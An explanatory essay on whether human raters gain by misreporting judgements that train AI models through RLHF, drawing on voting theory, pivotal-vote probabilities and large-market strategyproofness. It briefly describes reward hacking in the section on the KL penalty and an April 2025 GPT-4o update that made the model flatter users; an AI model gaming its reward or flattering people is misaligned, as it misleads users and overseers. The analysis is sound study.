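# Does strategic misreporting by human raters vanish when many raters train an AI?

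## How raters' judgements shape a model, and what misreporting is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Companies use it mainly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Such a model first trains on a very large body of text. It can then continue a passage, but it often answers questions badly. People compare its answers, and further training makes the kind of answer they prefer more likely. The people whose judgements are used in this training are called raters, or "labelers" or "annotators" in some papers.

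Raters have views about how a model should behave. One may want it to be blunter, and another may want it to favour one side of a political question. Because their judgements steer the model, a rater can sometimes bring it closer to what they want by giving a false judgement instead of a true one. Voters face the same temptation in elections. One might expect the temptation to fade when there are thousands of raters, since each has little influence on the model. Whether it does depends on how the judgements shape the model.

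### From a comparison to a trained model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; current version November 2026) divides the process into three steps. First, engineers train a language model to follow users' requests. Next, they collect human preferences and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that scores any answer to any prompt. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

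In the usual set-up, a rater sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. Some interfaces offer a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", though developers often reduce the rating to a choice between A and B before using it. Comparisons are popular because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Below, n is the number of raters and m is the number of judgements each rater gives.

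The reward model rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score r, and the probability that a rater picks A over B is

exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Engineers fit the model by finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice, they minimise the sum, over all comparisons, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the recorded winner beats the recorded loser. Each judgement therefore pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down in the same way, whether the judgement is true or false. The reward model is a language model with a final layer that outputs one number, so it can also score answers that no rater has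 seen.

The last step needs a brake. A language model that trains on the score alone can drift towards answers that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for distance from the starting model. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer with the same probability and grows as their probabilities part. According to *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025), the penalty also serves to preserve the quality of the model's language. Training then maximises

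average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the starting model,

where β sets how hard the training pushes. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the ideal solution: the trained model produces an answer with a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model times exp(β × r). With β at 10, a lead of only 0.1 in reward multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by 2.7. Small distortions in the reward model can thus become large ones in the finished system, and the finished system is what a rater with an agenda cares about.

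### Where people still do the judging

People were the only workable source of judgements for the first models of this kind. AI feedback, in which a model compares the answers, is now a default method. Lambert puts the price of one human comparison in 2026 at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a comparison by a leading AI model costs less than a cent. The first large documented use of AI feedback was Anthropic's constitutional AI, in which people write a list of principles and a model applies them to pairs of answers.

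Mathematics and programming often require no subjective judgement, because a program can check the answer, for instance against a known solution. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how recent work on open-ended tasks has turned to rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria. An AI judge assesses an answer on each criterion, and a formula combines the results into one reward.

Lambert reports that leading labs still regard human comparisons as a competitive advantage and buy them from firms that manage professional raters. A smaller contract costs about $500,000 and might deliver weekly batches for six weeks. Nobody outside the labs knows the mix of human and AI comparisons used to train the newest models. Early studies found that AI feedback could completely replace human feedback on chat tasks, but later ones found that a mixture, with people judging the hardest items,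 does better on a wider range of tests.

Experts can also influence a model through the rubrics used to score its answers. *C2* (2026), a paper on reward models that use rubrics, notes that most earlier methods take them from human annotators or proprietary AI models. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) applies expert guidance where answers can't be checked automatically. Someone who writes a criterion affects every answer the AI judge scores by it, which is far more than a single comparison.

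Ordinary users also rate a model's answers, perhaps without thinking of it as training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward signal. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The model became noticeably too eager to please, and the company began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after releasing it. Clicks from the public can evidently change a deployed model's behaviour even if nobody lies. The size of the change depends on the weight the company gives the signal as well as on the number of people clicking.

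So raters still have an incentive to misreport despite the spread of AI judges, but in a narrower set of cases, where human judgement is hardest to replace.

### Comparisons as votes

Raters disagree, but the standard reward model does not take the rater's identity as an input, so it has to fit one score per answer to conflicting judgements. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on the users' feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, although the few students who need it lose far more than the others gain. This happens because the scores in effect depend on how many users prefer each answer, regardless of how much each user has at stake.

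The voting rule at work is the Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda. It gives an option one point for every rival that a voter ranks below it, so with three options, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. When raters compare answers in pairs, an answer's Borda score is the share of raters who prefer it to a rival, averaged over the candidate answers. If the comparisons are unlimited and each answer's fitted score can take any value independently of the others, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks the answers exactly by their Borda scores.

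Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best fit, a small change in the score of an answer y cannot improve the result. Setting the corresponding derivative to zero yields an equation:

average over z of the predicted probability that y beats z = average over z of the actual share of raters who prefer y to z.

Here z runs over all the candidates, and a comparison of y with itself counts as a tie. The right-hand side is y's Borda score. The left-hand side increases with r(y) and has the same form for every answer, so the answer with the higher Borda score must have the higher r. The underlying equation goes back to Ernst Zermelo in 1929. Siththaranjan and colleagues stated the result for RLHF and concluded that raters can have a reason to give false rankings, since voting theorists have long known that the Borda count can reward them.

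For example, suppose four raters each compare all three pairs of the answers A, B and C. All four consider C the worst, but two like A best and two like B best.

| What the raters report | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four tell the truth | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| One of A's supporters ranks B below C | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| All four rank their favourite's rival last | 4 | 4 | 4 |

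If everyone is truthful, A and B tie. If one of A's supporters falsely judges C better than B, A wins. The raters still split evenly between A and B, and the lie only worsens B's results against C. Yet solving the equation above for the new reports gives A a lead of about 0.42 over B, so the reward model predicts that 60% of raters would choose A over B. If the starting model gives the three answers equally often and β is 5, the model trained on truthful reports gives A and B about half the time each. After the single lie, it gives A about 89% of the time and B about 11%. The lie also raises C, which the liar dislikes, but C's share stays far below one in a thousand.

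B's supporters can misreport in the same way. If all four raters do, every pair of answers ends in a 2–2 split, all three answers get equal scores, and a third of the time the trained model gives the answer that everybody considers worst.

Real training departs from this ideal case. Comparisons are sparse, and one set of parameters has to score every answer to every prompt, so the scores can't be set independently. Halpern and colleagues report that a model fitted under such restrictions can rank an answer below one that every rater considers worse. Some developers also replace the individual judgements with the majority's choice before fitting. This produces a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks each answer by how many other answers it beats by majority. The Borda result is therefore best taken as a rough guide to how deployed reward models handle disagreement.

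### Misreporting, carelessness and sabotage

The false judgement of C over B is a misreport, which is a judgement that differs from the rater's real preference and that the rater gives in order to change the model. A professional rater who follows the company's guidelines over their own taste is not misreporting, because they aim to do their job rather than to change the model. Nobody seems to know how common this is. Lambert lists whether paid raters follow their instructions or their own values as an open question.

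Carelessness also produces false judgements, as when a tired rater clicks the wrong button or misjudges a long answer. The rater isn't aiming for any particular result, so these errors tend to cancel out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the errors in raters' valuations are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, then under mild conditions the fitted scores still rank the answers by their average value to the raters. More data helps with such errors, but not with a shared habit, such as a liking for long answers, which pushes every judgement the same way. Misreports do not cancel like random slips, because each one favours something the rater wants.

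A saboteur, unlike a strategic rater, aims to damage the model. Researchers who study corrupted training data usually assume that an attacker controls some fraction of the judgements, and they prepare for the worst that attacker could do. A strategic rater is easier to deal with in one respect, because this rater lies only when lying produces a model the rater prefers, and has no reason to lie under a rule that removes the gain. Misreports, slips and sabotage may look exactly alike in a dataset, but they call for different remedies, and only misreporting responds to a change in incentives.

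Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, formally model the distinction between strategy and noise. Each rater has a true reward function. An honest rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry probabilities for that function, which include ordinary noise. A strategic rater picks a different function and answers as a person with those preferences would. In the model, raters cannot review their noisy choices and flip some of them, since that would make manipulation hard to distinguish from correcting mistakes.

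### Rules that leave nothing to gain

With this set-up one can define the central quantity. The gain from misreporting is

value of the trained model to the rater after a false report − its value to the same rater after a true report,

where the rater's true preferences determine both values, the other raters' reports stay fixed, and each value is an average over the noise in the rater's choices. A training rule is strategyproof if this gain is never above zero, whichever rater, whichever false report and whatever the others report. It is approximately strategyproof if the gain never exceeds a small stated amount, ε (epsilon). In the related field of machine-learned auctions, as An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, explain, the name for the largest gain open to a participant is "regret", and designers train the auction to keep it low.

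The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite separately proved, in 1973 and 1975, that full strategyproofness is very restrictive. Their result applies to any rule that picks one winner from people's rankings, where people may hold any ranking and at least three options can win. Either the rule always picks the favourite of one fixed person, or in some situations somebody gains by misreporting.

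Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the theorem to RLHF. They argue that a strategyproof training method must behave like either a dictatorship of one rater or a choice between two answers fixed in advance. In the worst case, such a method with n raters achieves at most 1/n of the average benefit that the best model would bring them, so this limit tightens as the number of raters grows. They also show that two existing methods for learning from raters with diverse preferences are not strategyproof.

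The theorem has less force where preferences have a simpler structure, as with ratings on a numerical scale. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, describe three raters who score an answer from 0 to 10. Their true ratings are 3, 6 and 6, and the average is 5. The first rater wants the result to be as close to 3 as possible and reports 0 instead, which lowers the average to 4 and halves its distance from the rater's ideal. If the developers used the median, the middle of the three ratings, the result would be 6 whether the first rater reported 3 or 0. The median is strategyproof for raters who care only about bringing the result closer to their own rating.

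Gibbard and Satterthwaite showed that a gain from misreporting must exist somewhere, but their theorem doesn't establish its size, so the gain might be negligible when there are many raters. Reporting 0 instead of 3 moves the average by a whole point when there are three raters, but by only a thousandth of a point when there are 3,000. However, Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a worst case for one of the existing methods, in which a single strategic rater overstates a preference about a feature of the answers that nobody cares about, and the resulting model can be almost arbitrarily bad for the group. Does the gain from misreporting vanish as the number of raters grows, and if it does, will raters report honestly?

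## How fast one rater's influence shrinks as the pool grows

A rater can gain from a misreport only by changing the model, so the rater's influence limits the gain. If the model responds smoothly to the average of the reports, this limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of raters. If training instead ends in a choice between discrete options, a rater's influence is the chance that their report changes which option is chosen. That chance can fall more slowly than 1/n or much faster, depending on how the other raters' opinions divide. The calculations in this section weight all raters equally and assume that only one considers lying.

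### When the outcome follows an average

Suppose n raters score an answer from 0 to 10 and the developers take the mean. One rater's true rating is 3, and everyone else reports 6. If that rater reports 3, the mean is 6 − 3/n. If they report 0, it is 6 − 6/n. Misreporting therefore moves the mean 3/n closer to 3, which is 0.003 points at n = 1,000 and 0.0003 at n = 10,000. No rater can move the mean by more than 10/n, because the scale is ten points long. If every rater gives m judgements, each rater's influence stays the same, because m judgements out of nm are still a share of 1/n.

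The Bradley–Terry reward model behaves much like a simple mean, although it isn't one. In the earlier example, the raters split evenly between A and B, and one of A's supporters falsely ranks B below C, the answer everyone likes least. With four raters, this lie gave A a lead of 0.42 over B. For a large pool of n raters, the same equations give a lead of about 2/n. The table shows how often the trained model then produces A for two values of β, the strength of the optimisation.

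| Raters (n) | A's lead over B | Share of A at β = 5 | Share of A at β = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.42 | 89% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 52.5% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 50.25% | 52.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 50.025% | 50.25% |

In the larger pools, making β ten times as large cancels the effect of having ten times as many raters. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*. Dividing the training objective by the weight of the KL penalty doesn't change which model is best, so weakening the penalty is the same as scaling up every reward, including the part that comes from a lie. One rater's influence in these pools therefore depends on β/n, and developers who optimise harder as their pool grows lose some of the protection that the extra raters provide.

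### Why a penalty keeps the reward model stable

One rater can move a fitted Bradley–Terry score by an unlimited amount, however large the pool. When all the raters in the example put C last, the fit has no finite solution, because it keeps improving as C's score falls. A single dissenting report makes the score finite again. This does little harm in the example, since the trained model hardly ever produces C in either case.

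Engineers can prevent such jumps with regularisation, which adds a penalty for large parameters to the quantity they minimise. The fit is then algorithmically stable, meaning that replacing one training example changes the result only slightly. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) studies this property for regularised learning in general, including learning with a KL penalty. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate, 2009) gives a short proof of the rate.

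Suppose the engineers minimise the average loss over N judgements plus (Λ/2) × the squared length of the parameter vector, where Λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the loss is convex, meaning that it never curves downwards, the penalty ensures that the objective's slope at a distance x from its minimum is at least Λx. Each judgement's loss has a slope of at most 1, so replacing one judgement changes the slope of the average by at most 2/N. The new objective's slope is zero at its minimum, so the old objective's slope there is at most 2/N. Hence Λx ≤ 2/N, and replacing one judgement moves the minimum by at most 2/(NΛ).

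The Bradley–Terry loss meets these conditions if the reward is a weighted sum of suitably scaled features of the answer. A rater who gives m of the nm judgements can then move the parameters by at most m × 2/(nmΛ) = 2/(nΛ). If Λ is 0.01, this limit is 0.2 for a pool of 1,000 raters and 0.02 for 10,000.

The second stage of training passes this small change on to the language model. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* bounds how much the change can grow in that stage. An answer's new probability is its starting probability times exp(β × r), where r is its reward, divided by the sum of these products over all answers. If no reward changes by more than Δ, the product and the sum each change by a factor of at most exp(βΔ), so the answer's probability changes by a factor of at most exp(2βΔ). The paper is about differential privacy, a guarantee that nobody can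 learn much about one person's data from a system's output, but the same bound limits how much one rater's data can change the model's output.

Under the paper's assumptions, flipping one judgement out of N changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most exp(ε), with

ε = (2 + 2exp(2B)) × k × d × β / N.

Here d is the number of features in the reward model, B limits the length of its parameter vector, and k is small when the comparisons cover all the features well. A rater who flips m of the nm judgements gets m times this amount, so the rate is again β/n.

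The constants matter a lot. Take B = 1, k = 1, β = 10 and 10,000 judgements. With 10 features, ε is about 0.17, so no answer can become more than 18% likelier. With 1,000 features, ε is about 17, and the guarantee is useless because an answer could become 19 million times likelier. Restoring the 18% limit would take a million judgements. These figures are upper limits, and a typical rater's influence may be far smaller, but the theory is reassuring only when judgements greatly outnumber features.

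The proofs also require a bowl-shaped objective, which deep neural networks don't have. So the 1/n rate is reliable for simple reward models but may be too optimistic for large networks.

### From a gradual shift to a switch

One rater's influence depends on the strength of the optimisation, β, as well as the number of raters, n. Suppose the trained model can give only two answers, A and B, and the starting model gives them equally often. If a share s of the raters picks A, A's fitted lead over B is ln(s/(1 − s)). Near an even split, one rater who switches from B to A raises s by 1/n and the lead by about 4/n. The trained model's probability of answering A then rises by about β/n. With β at 10 and 10,000 raters, the rise is about 0.1 percentage points.

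This formula stops working when β is large. Nearly all of the change from B to A then happens in a narrow window around a tie, with a width proportional to 1/β. If the raters are evenly split on average, chance moves the lead by about 2/√n from one pool to the next. Once β is well above √n, which is 100 for a pool of 10,000, the lead usually falls outside the window, and the model gives the majority answer. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes the same limit for a single error in how raters judge one action. When β is moderate, the error makes the action somewhat more likely, and in the limit the model always takes it.

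Developers also create sharp choices directly when they replace individual judgements with the majority's choice before fitting, or when they ask raters which of two versions of a model to release. In these cases n is the number of people who judged that pair, which may be much smaller than the whole pool.

### The chance of being pivotal

A rater is pivotal if their report changes which option wins. In a majority choice between two options with an odd number n of raters, this happens exactly when the other n − 1 raters split evenly. The chance of an even split depends on what one assumes about those raters.

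The traditional assumption is that every vote is an independent coin flip. Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002), in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, note that most calculations of voting power have used it. The chance of a tie among the others is then the number of ways to choose half of them, divided by 2 to the power n − 1. Le Breton, Lepelley and Smaoui (2016), in *Correlation, Partitioning and the Probability of Casting a Decisive Vote*, give the approximation for large n:

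chance of being pivotal ≈ √(2/(πn)).

One rater's chance of deciding the result is about 8% at n = 100 and 0.8% at n = 10,000. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√n because the number of votes for A typically differs from n/2 by about √n/2, so there are only a few times √n likely vote counts, and a tie is one of them. Halving the chance therefore takes four times as many raters. In a pool of 10,000, the chance is 80 times the rater's influence share of 0.01%.

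A rater's chance of being pivotal shrinks much faster as the pool grows if the other raters favor one option. If each of them independently picks A with a known probability p, the chance above is multiplied by (4p(1 − p))^(n/2). For p = 0.55, this factor is about 0.6 at n = 100, so the rater is still pivotal almost 5% of the time. The chance falls to about 0.02% at n = 1,000 and about one in a trillion trillion at n = 10,000. For p = 0.51, it is still about 0.1% at n = 10,000.

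Real raters rarely know the split so exactly. Suppose a rater considers every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely. The number of A's supporters among the other n − 1 raters is then equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to n − 1. One of these n possibilities is a tie, so the chance of being pivotal is exactly 1/n. At n = 10,000 this is 0.01%, which is far below the coin-flip figure but vastly above the figure for a known 55–45 split.

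These answers differ because they rest on different assumptions about p. A tie is a real possibility only if p lies within roughly 1/√n of one half. For someone who is unsure about p, the probability that it lies in that range is proportional to 1/√n. If it does, the chance of a tie is also proportional to 1/√n, so the overall chance is proportional to 1/n. The coin-flip model sets p at one half, which removes the first factor, while a known 55–45 split makes a tie very unlikely in a large pool.

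In general, the chance is about f(1/2)/n, where f is the density of the rater's beliefs about p. If the rater thinks A's support is equally likely to be anywhere between 45% and 55%, the density at one half is 10, so the chance is about 10/n, or 0.1% in a pool of 10,000.

The statisticians Good and Mayer published this approach in 1975, and the economists Chamberlain and Rothschild developed it independently in *A note on the probability of casting a decisive vote* (1981). According to Fischer's *The Probability of Being Decisive* (1999), researchers then largely forgot Good and Mayer's work and kept using a method that assumes voters know the split in advance. Le Breton and colleagues report that Chamberlain and Rothschild objected to such methods because their predictions change abruptly near a tie. The fall from 0.8% at p = 0.5 to practically nothing at p = 0.55 is an example.

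The philosopher Toby Ord shows in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024) that uncertainty can't push the chance of being pivotal far below 1/n unless the result is nearly certain in advance. He assumes only that the distribution of possible vote shares has a single peak. If the underdog has a 10% chance of winning, then 10% of the probability lies on the underdog's half of the scale. When the peak is on the favourite's side, the density rises across the underdog's half towards the middle, so at the middle it must be at least the average for that half, which is 10% divided by 1/2, or 0.2. The chance of being pivotal is therefore at least about 0.2/n. If the peak is on the underdog's side, the same reasoning gives a higher minimum.

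Election records fit the lower rates better than they fit the coin-flip model. In *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote*, Mulligan and Hunter found that about one vote in 100,000 in US congressional elections, and one in 15,000 in state legislative elections, went to a candidate who tied or won by a single vote. If voters flipped coins, the figure would be about one in 400 even in a district with 100,000 voters. Raters' shared backgrounds and instructions can also tilt a whole pool one way, although rater pools are not electorates.

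The number of voters a shared influence reaches matters more than how strong the influence is. Le Breton and colleagues divide voters into groups whose members tend to agree, with each group voting independently of the others. If the groups stay small as n grows, like couples or colleagues, the chance that one vote decides the outcome still falls as 1/√n. When all the voters come in pairs, it is 0.69/√n, compared with 0.80/√n when everyone votes independently. If the number of groups is fixed and the groups grow with the pool, like countries or professions, the chance falls as 1/n.

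### With two options, honesty is the best vote

A rater with an 8% chance of deciding a majority choice between two options still has no reason to lie. Misreporting changes the result only when that rater's vote decides it, and then the option the rater likes less wins. Honesty is therefore never worse than lying and sometimes better, whatever the other raters do and however many there are.

This protection requires that raters only choose between A and B, without saying how strongly they prefer one. If they can say that A is "much better" and the developers average the strengths, they may exaggerate. The protection also requires that the comparison affect only A and B. In RLHF, a rater compares two answers at a time, but the reward model combines all the comparisons and the trained model chooses among many answers. This is how a lie about B and C helped A in the example above.

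### Three or more options

With three or more options, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies, and voters can sometimes gain by misreporting. In 1975 the economist Prasanta Pattanaik conjectured that such opportunities become rarer for a single voter as the number of voters grows. Researchers have since tested this by measuring the share of all possible situations in which at least one voter could gain.

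Bezalel Peleg confirmed the conjecture in 1979 for scoring rules, which give an option points according to its place in each voter's ranking, as the Borda count does. He assumed that voters' rankings are independent draws from the same distribution. Baharad and Neeman (2002), in *The asymptotic strategyproofness of scoring and Condorcet consistent rules*, list several later comparisons of voting rules, including one by Shmuel Nitzan from 1985, and remark that many relied on simulations or on counting every case. They prove that the share falls as 1/√n for every scoring rule. Their proof allows neighbouring voters to have similar preferences, provided the similarity fades quickly with distance and each voter is equally likely to hold any ranking.

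Baharad and Neeman also calculate the share of situations open to manipulation under the Borda count with independent voters. They count a situation as open if two options' totals are so close that one more ballot could reverse their order. With three options, the share falls slowly as the pool grows, from 22.5% with six other voters to 10.1% with 30 and 7.9% with 50. Adding a fourth option raises the share with 30 other voters to 11.8%.

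Slinko (2000), in *On Asymptotic Strategy-Proofness of Classical Social Choice Rules*, extended the limit of order 1/√n to all the classical voting rules, assuming that voters are independent and every ranking is equally likely, which economists call impartial culture. Slinko's *How Large a Coalitional Should Be to Manipulate an Election?* gives a short proof for scoring rules that award a different number of points for each place, using the coin-flip argument with near-ties instead of exact ties. One ballot can change the gap between two options' totals by at most a fixed number of points, so a voter has an opportunity to manipulate the result only if some gap is already that small. Under impartial culture, the probability of any particular gap is at most a constant times 1/√n. Because only a fixed number of gaps are small enough, the probability that a voter has an opportunity is also at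 most of order 1/√n.

That is an upper limit. *On asymptotic strategy-proofness of the plurality and the run-off rules* (Slinko, 2002) proved that the true share is not much smaller for the plurality rule, under which the option with the most first places wins. For many other rules, including the Borda count, the best lower limit for a single voter was long of order 1/n⁶⁷. *The Impact of a Coalition* (Xia, 2023) showed that 1/√n is the true order for these rules too.

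Xia's result also covers voters with different tendencies, as long as they vote independently and each voter has at least some minimum probability of casting each ranking. If the voters' tendencies rule out a close contest, the chance of an opportunity shrinks exponentially, as it does with a known 55–45 split. But if an adversary can rewrite a fixed fraction of the votes after they are drawn, which is how Xia allows for strong correlation, the chance no longer falls as n grows. A group of voters who plan together also has far more power than one person. *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz, 2018) places the threshold between the two extremes in its title at a group size of order √n.

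The rate also falls to 1/n here when the overall division of opinion is uncertain. Slinko (2002), in *On Asymptotic Coalitional Strategy-Proofness of Social Choice Rules under the IAC Assumption*, treats every possible set of counts of voters holding each ranking as equally likely. This assumption, called impartial anonymous culture, makes voters resemble one another. Baharad and Neeman illustrate it with an urn containing one ball for each ranking. Each voter draws a ball, adopts its ranking, and puts it back with another ball for the same ranking, so popular rankings become more popular. This makes lopsided results common and near-ties rare. For scoring rules and rules that eliminate options in stages, the share of cases in which a single voter can gain by misreporting is at most a constant times 1/n.

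A large pool doesn't by itself guarantee that one rater's influence shrinks. Baharad and Neeman construct a rule for three options, A, B and C, that selects the option that beats each of the others by a majority, if there is one. Otherwise, A wins if an even number of voters rank it first, and B wins if an odd number do. One voter can always change an even number into an odd one. If all rankings are equally likely, about 8.8% of situations have no majority winner even in very large groups, so opportunities to manipulate the result never disappear. No developer would choose this rule on purpose, but it shows that the limits hold only if the outcome depends on totals that one ballot can barely change.

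Each of these shares is the fraction of situations in which some rater who knew every other report could gain by misreporting. Raters seldom know that much, so successful manipulation should be rarer still, as Baharad and Neeman point out. But the shares are averages over hypothetical pools, and an actual pool may be an exception, like the worst case that Kleine Buening and colleagues constructed for an RLHF method.

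The table brings together the rates and the conditions for each.

| How reports determine the outcome | Condition | How one rater's influence falls | Can a misreport pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of ratings | None | As 1/n | Yes |
| Regularised reward model with a KL penalty | Simple reward model, good data coverage, fixed β | As β/n | Yes |
| Deep reward model | No convexity | Unknown, because the proofs of 1/n do not apply | Yes |
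| Majority between two options | Independent raters, even split | √(2/(πn)), or 0.8% at n = 10,000 | No |
| Majority between two options | Independent raters, known 55–45 split | Exponentially, to almost zero at n = 10,000 | No |
| Majority between two options | Uncertain split | f(1/2)/n, or 0.01% at n = 10,000 if every split is equally likely | No |
| Classical rules, three or more options | Independent raters, all rankings equally likely | Opportunities fall as 1/√n | Yes, near a tie |
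| Scoring and elimination rules, three or more options | All sets of counts equally likely | Opportunities fall at least as fast as 1/n | Yes, near a tie |
| Baharad and Neeman's odd-or-even rule | All rankings equally likely | Opportunities stay near 8.8% | Yes |

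## What large-market theorems guarantee and what they assume

Economists have studied misreporting in large groups mainly in markets, where traders can gain by misstating what they want. They have proved that under many market rules this gain vanishes as the number of traders grows. The theorems also apply to raters who train a shared AI model, but they guarantee much less in that setting because nearly every training rule satisfies them, including rules under which a rater always does best by lying.

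### From exchange economies to matching

In the standard model of an exchange economy, traders report how much of each good they would buy or sell at every price, and an organiser finds the prices at which supply equals demand. A buyer can gain by understating their demand, which lowers the price of whatever they still buy. In 1976 John Roberts and Andrew Postlewaite showed that this gain shrinks towards zero as the number of traders grows, provided that prices respond continuously to the reports. *Ordinal Efficiency, Fairness, and Incentives*, by Liu and Pycia, lists Hammond (1979), Champsaur and Laroque (1982) and Jackson (1992) among those who built on this analysis.

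Later work dealt with goods that people receive without paying, such as school places. One method is the probabilistic serial rule, which Nguyen, Teytelboym and Vardi (2025) describe in *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment*. Everyone "eats" their favourite available item at the same speed, and the fraction a person eats becomes their probability of receiving it. Someone can gain by misreporting their preferences so that they start on a popular second choice and return to an unpopular favourite later. Kojima and Manea noted in 2010 that this no longer helps in a large enough market made of copies of a smaller one. In 2009, Kojima and Pathak proved a similar result for matching students with colleges. If students list only a limited number of colleges, the share of colleges that can gain by misreporting falls toward zero as the market grows.

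### The definition, and which rules meet it

Azevedo and Budish (2019), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, brought such results under one definition. Take a participant whose true preferences are t. The other n − 1 reports are independent draws from a distribution μ that gives every possible report some chance. Let V(t′) be the average value to this participant, by their true preferences, of reporting t′. A rule is strategyproof in the large if, for every such μ and every ε above zero, there is a number of participants beyond which

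V(t′) − V(t) ≤ ε, for every t and every false report t′.

The left-hand side is the expected gain from misreporting. The other participants needn't be honest, because μ describes their reports, not their preferences. But the participant must choose a report without knowing what the others actually reported.

A pay-as-bid auction of many identical items fails this test because each winner pays their own bid. Suppose the lowest winning bid is reliably near 60. A person who values the item at 100 makes no profit by bidding 100, but bidding 61 wins the item and leaves a profit of 39, whether there are a hundred bidders or a million. In a uniform-price auction, all winners pay the same price, so a low bid saves money only if it changes that price.

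School admissions under the Boston mechanism are another example. Each school first admits applicants who ranked it first, then gives any leftover places to others. Suppose a family values its favourite school at 1, its second choice at 0.8 and any other school at 0. The favourite has three first-choice applicants per place, and the second choice also fills up in the first round, with five applicants for every four places. An honest ranking gives the family an expected value of 1/3, while ranking the second choice first gives it 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. This gain from misreporting is the same in a city of any size if the ratios of applicants to places stay the same.

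Azevedo and Budish classify the main rules as follows.

| What the rule allocates | Fails | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Many identical items for sale | Pay-as-bid auction | Uniform-price auction |
| One place per person | Boston mechanism | Probabilistic serial rule |
| Bundles, such as course timetables | Harvard Business School's draft, in which students' rankings pick courses in turn | Approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, in which students spend nearly equal token budgets |
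| Partners in a two-sided market | Priority matching, which first pairs those who rank each other highest | Deferred acceptance, in which applicants work down their lists while the other side keeps its best offer so far |

They also review evidence from practice and find that participants do misreport under the rules that fail.

### Why one report barely registers

Azevedo and Budish's main theorem covers rules that treat participants alike. Such a rule is strategyproof in the large if no participant would rather have what another receives, except as a result of random tie-breaking.

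The proof splits the gain from a false report into two parts. First, the participant receives what people who make that report receive, which can't be an improvement if no participant envies another. Second, the false report changes the overall count of reports, and so perhaps the prices everyone faces. This can be a gain, but it shrinks as the market grows because the count already varies at random.

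For example, if 10,000 people answer a yes-or-no question by independent coin flips, the number of yeses averages 5,000 and typically differs from that by about 50. If one person switches from no to yes, the whole distribution shifts up by one. The old and new distributions overlap so much that, under any rule based on the count, the switch makes no outcome more than 0.8 percentage points more likely. If the best outcome is worth 1 to that person and the worst 0, the expected gain from switching is at most 0.008. This equals the chance, given above, of being pivotal in a majority vote, because majority rule responds most strongly to such a shift.

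The limit on the gain depends on the requirement that every report have some chance of occurring. If each of the others answers yes with a probability of only one in a thousand, the expected number of yeses is about ten, so an additional one stands out more and the limit rises from 0.8% of the scale to 12.5%. If nobody else ever answers yes, a rule can detect a single yes and respond to it however large the pool is.

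### Why a shared model passes so easily

Azevedo and Budish's main examples are auctions, assignment and matching, in which a participant's report helps decide what that participant receives. Voting and the training of a single AI model also fit their definition, as special cases in which everyone receives the same thing. Nobody can envy anybody else in these cases, so the first part of the gain from misreporting is always zero. A rater can affect only the overall count of reports, and that effect fades as the number of raters grows. Every training rule that treats raters alike and draws on a fixed list of possible reports is therefore strategyproof in the large.

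Some absurd rules pass this test. Suppose raters choose between two versions of a model, and the developers release the one with fewer votes. A rater who prefers version A should vote for B, because whenever that vote changes the outcome, it makes A win. Voting honestly never helps the rater and sometimes hurts. Yet with 10,000 raters, a single vote changes the outcome at most 0.8% of the time, and this chance goes to zero as the pool grows. The rule therefore passes, even though every rater who understands it has a reason to lie.

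Baharad and Neeman's odd-or-even rule also passes, although one rater can still change the winner however large the pool is. The guarantee depends on the rater's ignorance of the count as well as on the size of the pool. A rater who doesn't know whether the number of first-place rankings for A is odd or even can't tell which report would help, so the expected gain from misreporting disappears. Showing the rater a running tally would restore the full gain.

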